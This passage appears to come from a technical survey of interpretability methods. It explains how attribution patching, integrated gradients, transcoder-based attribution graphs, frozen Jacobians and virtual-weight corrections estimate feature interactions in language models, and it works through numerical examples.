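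The $t^2$ term makes the curve a parabola, whereas a plain neuron in the same region would give a straight line. With $g$, $u$, $p$ and $q$ all equal to 1, the slope at $t = 0$ is 2, which predicts that lowering the feature by 1 would reduce the output by 2, but the output falls only from 1 to 0. Over thousands of neurons, the $pq$ terms may partly cancel, so the size of the effect in a real gated MLP is an open question.

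Comparing the second-order term with the first-order term can reveal untrustworthy slopes. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as $\frac{1}{2}|\delta^\top H \delta|$ divided by the size of the first-order term, where $\delta$ is the change and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

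The score would miss a change in which feature ranks 32nd. In that case the slope is 0.02 and the second derivative is zero, so the score would be 0, its most reassuring value, even though the activation falls by 4. Zhang and Wang assume a smooth function in their error bounds and leave the nonlinearity of SAE encoders to future work. For a single MLP, the change is easy to measure directly. Setting each of the 32 active upstream features to zero in turn takes 32 extra runs of the MLP and the output encoder per token, and each run gives the change in every downstream feature, including those that were inactive.

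## Choosing the point at which to take the gradient

We predict how a downstream feature responds to a change in an upstream one by multiplying the size of the change by a slope. If the function between the two features is nonlinear, the prediction depends on the linearization point, which is the set of activation values at which we take the slope.

### The options

Let $h$ be the downstream feature's activation as a function of one upstream feature's activation, which is $a$ on the text under study. We want to know how much $h$ falls when the upstream feature moves from $a$ to a reference value $a_0$. Setting $a_0 = 0$ removes the feature, but $a_0$ can also be the feature's activation on a contrasting prompt, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher". A feature equally active on both prompts then has zero effect, however steeply $h$ changes with it.

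Take $h = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ with $x = 3$ and a reference of zero. Removing $x$ lowers $h$ from 2 to 0, so the true effect is 2. The table compares the estimates and the computation each one requires for one downstream feature and $n$ upstream features.

| Slope taken at | Estimate of $h(a) - h(a_0)$ | Example | Backward passes, features moved together | Backward passes, each moved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
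| Observed activation | $(a - a_0)\,h'(a)$ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero or the contrasting activation | $(a - a_0)\,h'(a_0)$ | 0 | 1 | $n$ |
| Midpoint | $(a - a_0)\,h'\big(\tfrac{a + a_0}{2}\big)$ | 3 | 1 | $n$ |
| $N$ points along the path | $\frac{a - a_0}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} h'\big(a_0 + \tfrac{k - 1/2}{N}(a - a_0)\big)$ | 2 with $N = 3$ | $N$ | $nN$ |

Each new point also needs a forward pass, and using a contrasting prompt requires one more to find $a_0$. Taking the gradient at the observed activation requires the least compute because no feature has been changed, so all the upstream features share one point.

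At the observed activation, $x = 3$, the slope of $h$ is 1. A straight line with that slope would fall by 3 to reach −1 at $x = 0$, but $h$ never goes that low. At $x = 0$, $h$ is flat, so the slope there predicts no change. The midpoint, $x = 1.5$, is above the threshold, so the slope there is still 1 and again predicts a fall of 3. The midpoint slope is more accurate on smooth bends and is exact for any parabola. For example, when $t$ goes from 0 to −1 in the gated neuron $(1 + t)^2$, the slope at $t = 0$ predicts twice the true fall, while the slope at the midpoint predicts it correctly.

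The last row uses integrated gradients. With three points, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the slopes are 0, 1 and 1, so the estimate is $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. It is exact partly by luck, because the threshold lies a third of the way along the path. Two points would give 1.5 and ten would give 2.1. For a continuous function, the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of points, $N$, grows.

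TopK breaks that guarantee because it makes activations jump. If the curve is flat on both sides of the jump, every slope we sample is 0, and so is the average. Using the pre-activation as the target avoids the jump.

### From attribution patching to sparse feature circuits

Researchers use gradients because testing components one at a time is so expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each would need its own forward pass. Attribution patching, which they credit to Neel Nanda, replaces those runs with two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting one, the estimated change in the model's output score $m$ is

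$$(a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts their number in GPT-2 small at around 10,000, even when the units are whole attention heads and MLPs.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended the method to SAE features. For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$, they score the edge as

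$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\; \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\; (u' - u),$$

again with both derivatives taken on the original prompt. The middle factor is the Jacobian entry. The other two weight it by how much the upstream feature changes and how much the downstream feature affects the answer. A steep slope into a feature with no influence on the answer therefore scores zero. Between SAEs on the residual stream at adjacent layers, they also subtract the effect that passes through attention and MLP features in between, since those features have edges of their own.

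Before computing any edges, Marks and colleagues decided which features belonged in the circuit. The single gradient estimated most features' effects accurately but underestimated them in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged the gradient over ten points instead. These points run from the reference to nine tenths of the way to the observed activation, and averaging over them gives an estimate of 1.8 in the ReLU example. The printed formula omits the division by ten. The edge formula still uses the single gradient of the output, so edges into those early features are probably too weak.

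In a test of the method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the test keeps a set of features and sets everything else to its average value, so it evaluates the choice of features but not the edges.

### Where a single gradient fails

Saturated attention is one reason the gradient's estimate can fail. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of its score. If the score is 6 relative to the other positions, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If the contrasting prompt lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a drop of only 0.02.

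AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The gradient can also give a poor estimate when a component affects the output directly and later layers counteract it. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the effect through one later layer is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value. An edge through an MLP is prone to the same error because it sums positive and negative contributions from thousands of neurons.

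To catch such cases, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds up the absolute estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the counteracting layer in this example gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is $11/11 = 1$. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, but it is large enough to keep the component in the ranking.

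Kramár and colleagues tested only whether AtP\* ranks components well, since they recommend checking the top ones by patching them directly. They give no evidence that the estimated effect sizes are accurate. AtP\* also did notably worse when they swapped the prompts' roles, running the model on the contrasting prompt and patching in activations from the original, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. So at least for this method, the results depend on which end of a change is used as the linearization point.

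### Replacing or correcting the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. RelP treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants. It halves the gradient at multiplicative gates so that the two factors don't both get full credit. It treats the GELU function as multiplication by $\text{GELU}(z)/z$, held constant.

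This constant is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, so it gives the exact effect of setting the neuron's input to zero. At $z = -0.75$, GELU's gradient is almost 0, although its output is −0.17. The constant there is 0.227, and $0.227 \times (-0.75)$ gives the output of −0.17. Biases still cause errors. In the ReLU example, the neuron's input is $x - 1 = 2$ and its output is also 2, so the constant is 1. The estimated effect of removing $x$ is then 3, the same as with the gradient.

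Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompts whose correct completion is a name. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Correlation ignores overall scale, so even 0.956 doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, feature circuits found with RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as circuits found by averaging gradients at ten points, and RelP needed only one gradient.

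Zhang and Wang instead correct the gradient's estimate by adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, the second-order term that their reliability score is based on. They also tried splitting the change into five steps and correcting the estimate for each step. The table again gives the average error on the five largest effects.

| Task and model | Single gradient | With second-order term | Five corrected steps | Ten-point average |
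|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person, GPT-2 | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Naming the right person, Pythia-410M | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Recalling a fact, Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Recalling a fact, Pythia-410M | 69% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

The second row shows the danger of a single correction when the change is large. The remaining errors in the last three rows are puzzlingly large. Each component moves alone here, so the average along its path should approach the true effect as the number of points grows. Yet on the naming task in Pythia-410M, the error stayed between 17% and 19% when Zhang and Wang used about 40 points instead of ten. There may be very sharp bends along the path, or the gradient may not correspond exactly to the change they patched in.

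A single gradient worked much better for SAE features. Zhang and Wang took about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small's residual stream and estimated the effect of swapping a name in the prompt. Even without correction, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. Guo and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 for GPT-2 came from removing features, which is often a larger change than swapping a name.

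A strong objection to these corrections is that they take more compute than measuring the effect exactly. Correcting one component's estimate takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while a single forward pass with the component changed gives the exact effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates' errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign. They therefore measure a sample of components exactly, shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and use the rest of their exact runs on the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact runs on the largest estimates.

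They also found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts doesn't remove it. On factual recall, adding each attention head's average measured error to its averaged estimate reduced the error by 75% to 79%. They tested neurons and attention heads, but slopes between features, averaged over many tokens, could be biased in the same way.

### The true activation or its reconstruction

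Even before changing any feature, we can take the MLP's Jacobian at the true activation $x$ or at the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The choice can change the result. If a ReLU neuron's input is 0.2 at $x$ and −0.1 at $\hat{x}$, its slope is 1 at $x$ and 0 at $\hat{x}$.

In their derivation for Jacobian SAEs, Farnik and colleagues take the slopes at $\hat{x}$. But their final training setup runs the MLP on $x$, so the neuron inputs at $x$ are already available and would be easier to use. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code to see which slopes the penalty uses.

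Marks and colleagues take the slopes at $x$. They write $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error, and hold $\epsilon$ constant while differentiating. If they recomputed $\epsilon$ as $x - \hat{x}$ whenever a feature changed, the error would cancel the change and every slope would be zero. In their SAEs, the error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

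Slopes at $x$ describe what the MLP did on the actual text, so they are better for explaining a particular output, while slopes at $\hat{x}$ describe an MLP that receives only what the dictionary captures. Either can be right, but any test of the slopes should use the same point. For example, a test of slopes taken at $x$ should change the feature and then add $\epsilon$ back before running the MLP. If the two sets of slopes differ a lot, the dictionary is probably missing something that the MLP responds to.

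### Moving one feature or all of them

A path average also depends on how the other upstream features change along the path. In the earlier example of $h = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ with $a = b = 1$, moving each feature alone gives two effects of 1, which sum to twice $h$. If both features move from 0 to 1 together, the slope with respect to each is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. Each feature's effect is then 0.5, and the two sum to $h$.

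The effects of 1 are correct for removing one feature, and the shares of 0.5 divide the total. Splitting the joint effect equally is a convention.

When only one feature changes, there is little reason to average slopes, because evaluating $h$ at both ends of the path gives the exact difference. Path averages are more useful when several features change together, because $N$ points are then enough to cover any number of upstream features.

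Marks and colleagues process all features that don't depend on one another in the same runs. This keeps the compute from growing with the number of features, but the features in one dictionary move together. Features in later dictionaries need separate runs, so the extra compute grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model.

EAP-IG, a variant of edge attribution patching, interpolates between the input embeddings of the two prompts, so all the internal features change together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that it is meant for cases where the gradient on the original prompt is close to zero. Its drawback is that internal features no longer move in a straight line, although the formula still multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the activations on the two prompts. Suppose an input value $t$ goes from 0 to 1, an internal feature equals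 $t^2$, and the output is the square of that feature. The feature and the output both change by 1. The output's gradient with respect to the feature is $2t^2$, which averages $\tfrac{2}{3}$ along the path, so the estimate is $\tfrac{2}{3}$ instead of 1, and using more points doesn't remove the error.

Zhang and Wang compared these methods on edges between model components, using a public benchmark with six combinations of model and task. In all six combinations, EAP-IG was better than a single gradient at finding edges that support the correct answer. It was also better at finding edges that reproduce the full model's behaviour in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but worse on all three tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Moving each edge alone, with five corrected steps, beat both methods on both measures in five of the six combinations. This suggests moving edges separately is more accurate, although the second-order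 correction may account for some of the advantage.

### Which choice fits which question

The slope at the observed activation is, by definition, the right measure of the effect of a small change. It is also the practical choice for a penalty that training has to compute at every step.

The best way to find out what would happen if a feature were absent is to remove it and run the model. This is practical for all the active features around one MLP. Over longer stretches with thousands of candidates, multiplying each feature's slope by its activation can give a shortlist of features to test by removal. The shortlist will miss features that act through saturated attention or a flat part of a curve, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

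Dividing a downstream feature's activation among its inputs so that the shares add up requires moving all the upstream features together. If the dictionary uses TopK, the target should be the pre-activation. Taking the gradient at ten points is a reasonable start, and doubling that number shows whether the shares still change.

A pair of contrasting prompts suits questions about why the model gives two different answers, and it keeps features closer to activations that real text produces. Taking the gradient on both prompts takes only one more backward pass. If the two estimates disagree, as 3 and 0 do in the ReLU example, the edge needs to be measured with an exact run.

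For a feature that is inactive on the text, slope times activation is always zero. The slope at zero predicts the effect of switching the feature on slightly, but it can miss a threshold at a higher activation. In the ReLU example, the slope at $x = 0$ is 0, yet raising $x$ from 0 to 3 raises $h$ by 2. It is therefore safer to set the feature to an activation it often reaches on other texts and measure what changes.

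## Tracing edges across many layers with the nonlinearities frozen

Ameisen and colleagues make the direct effect of one feature on another linear in their attribution graphs, so they don't need to choose where to take the slope. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and freeze the model's other nonlinear parts at their values on one prompt. An edge can then span any number of layers and still equal an exact slope times an activation. The edges leave out any effect a feature would have by changing the frozen parts.

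### Building a graph for one prompt

1. Run the model on the prompt and store every attention weight, every normalization denominator, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Run the transcoder on the stored MLP inputs to find which features are active at each token position, and how strongly.
3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the MLP's true output and keep the difference as an error node.
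4. Treat the attention weights, the denominators and the MLP outputs as constants, so that no gradient flows through them.
5. Run one backward pass from each output token of interest and one from each active feature.

Steps 1 to 4 give what Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. On this prompt it reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. This match is not evidence that the features explain anything, since a useless transcoder with huge error nodes would match just as well. A harder test is to leave out the error nodes and let each layer's errors feed into the next. Run this way, the largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the model on about half of the test prompts.

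The finished graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes, and the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens). Embeddings and error nodes have only outgoing edges.

The backward pass in step 5 starts with the target feature's encoder vector, placed as a gradient at the input of its MLP. At each earlier point in the model, the gradient gives the slope of the target's pre-activation with respect to the stream there. A source node's edge is the dot product of that gradient with what the node writes at that point, so a single pass gives every edge into the target. For a logit, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* starts from the token's unembedding vector (the direction in the stream that raises its score) minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, so the edges measure support for that token relative to the others.

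The number of passes grows with the number of active features, and therefore with the length of the prompt. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the logits and, at each step, process the feature with the most influence on the logits so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* stops after 7,500 features, which takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

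### The frozen Jacobian

The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J_\ell\; d_s^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the decoder vector the source writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. $J_\ell$ is the frozen Jacobian from the residual stream after that output at the source's position to the target's MLP input at the target's position. The sum covers all the layers a cross-layer feature writes to, and with a per-layer transcoder it has one term.

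If no head carries information between the two features, $J_\ell$ is just the identity matrix divided by a normalization scale, and the edge is essentially the source's activation times the virtual weight. Heads add further routes. At each attention layer, a vector can stay where it is through the residual connection, or a head $h$ can copy it from position $q$ to position $p$. The residual step multiplies it by $I$, and the head step multiplies it by $A^h_{pq} W_O^h W_V^h$, the frozen attention weight times the OV matrix. A path makes one such choice per layer, and its matrix is the product of its steps. The frozen Jacobian is the sum over all paths:

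$$J = \sum_{\text{paths}}\; \prod_i \pi_i.$$

In a small example, the residual stream is a single number at each position, there is no normalization, and each of the two attention layers has one head. The source is at position 1 and the target is at position 2. The OV matrix is 0.5 in the first layer and 1 in the second. In the first layer, position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4. In the second layer, both weights are 0.5. Position 1 can only attend to itself.

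| First layer | Second layer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, stays at 1 | Head copies 1 to 2 | $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ |
| Head copies 1 to 2 | Residual, stays at 2 | $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ |
| Head copies 1 to 1 | Head copies 1 to 2 | $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ |
| Head copies 1 to 2 | Head copies 2 to 2 | $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ |

The frozen Jacobian is 1.2. If the source has an activation of 2 and the encoder and decoder are both 1, the edge is 2.4. Listing every path is impractical in a real model, because ten layers with 12 heads each have about 138 billion paths, even counting only those that stay at one position. The backward pass computes the sum over all paths without listing them.

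None of these paths goes through another feature. If the source affects the target through a third feature, that effect appears in the graph as two consecutive edges.

Because everything between the nodes is linear, the edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues write this sum with the slopes alone, but it holds only when each slope is multiplied by its source's activation. Their transcoders have no bias terms. If a transcoder has them, they add a constant to the sum.

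A feature's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation, but because of the threshold, removing a source may not change the feature's activation by the size of its edge. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 has three incoming edges, of 2.4, −0.6 and 0.3. Its pre-activation is 2.1, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 2.1. Without the first source, the pre-activation would be −0.3 and the feature would be off. Its activation would therefore fall by 2.1, although the edge is 2.4.

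### What freezing removes

The largest omission is the effect of features on attention weights. When the stream at position $q$ changes slightly, the part of a head's output that comes from $q$ changes by

$$A_{pq} W_O W_V\, \delta x_q + \delta A_{pq}\, W_O W_V\, x_q.$$

Freezing keeps the first term and drops the second. It also drops the effect of a change at position $p$ on where the head attends. A feature that acts only by redirecting attention therefore has an edge of exactly zero, and recovering its effect requires QK attribution.

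Freezing the normalization denominator removes the $u u^\top/d$ term from LayerNorm's derivative, where $u$ is the normalized vector and $d$ is its number of entries. This matters most for changes in the direction of the stream. If a group of features makes the whole centred stream 10% longer, the true normalized vector stays the same, but the frozen Jacobian predicts that it grows by 10%. The true and frozen Jacobians agree for changes at right angles to the stream.

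Freezing the MLP outputs removes every path through the model's own MLPs. The transcoder's features replace these paths, but only as accurately as the transcoder approximates the MLPs. The graph treats the transcoder's errors as fixed, so no edges lead into the error nodes. In the real model, changing an early feature would usually change the errors in later layers. The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, including any that other features have suppressed.

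Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose open-source library *circuit-tracer* implements the method, therefore call the edge weights exact given the frozen values. Those values come from the prompt, so the linearization point is still the observed activation, even though it no longer appears in the edge formula.

### A worked case: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph for that token has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, the word's features feed into features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these feed into a "say DAG" feature and the logit. The words and the letters are at different positions, so the edges between them run through the OV circuits of attention heads. Each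 group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit. Features that represent being inside an acronym and following an initial N also support the answer.

This description simplifies the graph, in which three separate features are active on "Digital", each for a different capitalisation or context. Ameisen and colleagues merged them by hand into one "supernode", because all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

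The word "National" is almost absent from the graph and has minimal influence on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, which the graph cannot show. That is plausible, since the attention heads have to skip a word whose initial the prompt already contains. Another possibility is that the model has little further use for the word once the N is there. Either explanation would make the edges from "National" small. Ameisen and colleagues' interventions on this prompt would not distinguish between the two, because those interventions also kept the attention patterns fixed.

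The method has since worked on open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph for Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" features to "say Austin" features, and shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. A list of the active features would not have shown that the model used both routes.

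### How much of the computation a graph captures

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to find out which nodes matter. Take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\hat{E}$ is the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns, then

$$B = \hat{E} + \hat{E}^2 + \hat{E}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{E})^{-1} - I$$

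adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. The row of $B$ for the output token, $o$, gives each node's influence on the answer. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that make up 80% of this influence, and then the edges that make up 98% of what remains. That typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The same matrix gives two scores for how much the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and never meets an error node. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write it as $\sum_{e} B_{o,e}$, summed over the embeddings $e$. The completeness score first finds, for each node $v$, the share $f_v$ of its input that comes from nodes other than errors, and then averages these shares by influence:

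$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}},$$

where the output itself counts with a weight of 1.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/1.8 \approx 0.67$. The well-explained last step raises the completeness score, while the replacement score falls with every link in the chain. If every node got 90% of its input from non-error nodes, a five-link chain would have a replacement score of only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

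In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for their 10-million-feature transcoder, beside a representative graph for a sentence ending in "telephone". *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on two small open models. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported results for the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
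|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer research model | Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, 10 active features in every layer | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, budget shared across a batch | 0.578 | 0.889 |
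| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The second and last rows differ in model, prompts and dictionary size, so they don't show that replacement scores stayed the same for a year and a half. Prompts alone can change the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose with conversation length across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns.

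The four Qwen rows are comparable, since Zhuo and colleagues used the same 100 prompts for each. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features per token across all 36 layers, while the simpler version keeps ten in each layer. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, now get 12 to 14 features, while the last layer gets fewer than one on average. The change raised the replacement score by 0.04. The JumpReLU transcoder came second on replacement despite having the worst reconstruction, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its 452 active features per token. More active features create more paths for influence to avoid the error nodes, so a replacement score means little without the number of active features.

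Better predictions don't guarantee a higher replacement score either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to make the model running on them predict more like the original. The gap between their predictions (the KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Neither score penalizes a graph for missing attention effects, because both treat the frozen attention weights as given. A graph could therefore score 1 on both without explaining why a head attended where it did. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation, because edges of 10 and −9 count as 19 units of influence when their net effect is 1. A transcoder can also score well while skipping steps that the network uses. The toy lookup table in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* skipped such a step yet left no error on the path to the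 answer.

Something similar may happen in real models. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer graph collapsed them into features in layer 1, which made it much easier to read, but it no longer showed the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, as the per-layer graph did. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder uses about 14 features in layer 3, more than that layer's low reconstruction error would suggest, and they connect this with the same incentive to write early to every later layer. A high replacement score may come partly from having fewer links where errors can occur.

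Low scores are easier to interpret. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see refusal features at the end of the prompt but could not trace what had activated them.

### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph is what Lindsey and colleagues call an "execution trace". It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds any two numbers. For general rules the natural place to look is the virtual weights, which don't depend on the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$ is

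$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{(\ell)}.$$

This is the edge formula without the activation or attention. On a given prompt, normalization rescales all of a target's inputs by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

Most large virtual weights are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. A few made sense, such as one with an "Ultimate frisbee" feature, but many had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share one stream, so every pair overlaps somewhat, including pairs that are never active together. By a rough calculation, two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, but among 10 million random directions, the one that best matches a given feature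 will have a dot product of around 0.16 with it by chance.

To see how often this happens, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. Some of those pairs might be active together in other text, so this evidence is only suggestive.

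The obvious remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) does this by averaging the source's contributions. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often unrelated to a feature's main meaning:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{st}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

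In the second of three example pairs of features, the source is active at 4 and the target at 3 on the same 1% of tokens. The target is also active at 1 on another 1% of tokens, where the source is inactive.

| Pair | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together, unrelated | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Source helps to activate target | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.3 |
| Source always switches target off | −2 | 0 | 0 |

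Both corrections remove the accidental connection in the first row and keep the one in the second. ERA is small in the second row because it averages over all the tokens on which nothing happens. TWERA divides by $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$, so a target's rarity doesn't lower its value. In the third row, neither correction can distinguish perfect suppression from interference.

For the game feature, ranking by TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones. It also moved many connections with tiny virtual weights to the top because their features are so often active together. The ranking then reflects the data more than the weights, and Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that it depends on the choice of dataset.

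One proposed check on individual features takes each transcoder feature, keeps only the upstream features whose virtual weights are statistical outliers, and collects the tokens associated with them. It then runs those tokens through the model and discards any that fail to activate the transcoder feature. This works well for features that respond to particular words, but features that depend on context may not respond to any token on its own, in which case the check leaves them without a description.

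Narrowing the domain can also help. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5. This approach needs no correction for co-activation, so it can keep inhibitory weights, but it requires a task with a small, complete set of inputs, and few tasks have one.

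All these weights describe only what a feature does at its own token position. In the acronym graph, the edges from words to letters run through attention heads, so virtual weights would miss all of them. One could compute a separate weight for each head by putting its OV matrix between the decoder and the encoder, but the size of the effect on any prompt would still depend on how strongly the head attends from one position to the other.

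## Measuring interactions that act through attention patterns

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally ..." with "Sally". In the frozen attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for this prompt, a strong edge runs from features on the first "Sally" straight to the "Sally" logit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this edge shows the model answered "Sally" because some heads attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why they attended there rather than to "visiting" or "sad". The graph therefore leaves unexplained the main part of the computation on this prompt, which is choosing where to attend.

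Their method adds two measurements to the graph. QK attribution splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and head loadings show which heads carry an edge.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head computes a score for each pair of positions, and a softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Leaving out a constant scale, the score between query position $q$ and key position $k$ is

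$$S_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either stream vector if the other stays fixed. With an SAE on the residual stream, each vector is a sum of features, a bias and a reconstruction error:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \epsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j d_j + b + \epsilon_k.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$S_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\, w_{ij} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top W_{QK} b + \sum_j c_j\, b^\top W_{QK} d_j + b^\top W_{QK} b + E,$$

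where $w_{ij} = d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j$ is a fixed weight for each pair of features and $E$ holds the five terms that contain a reconstruction error. If the model normalizes the stream first, the feature vectors have to go through a linearized version of that step before they enter the formula.

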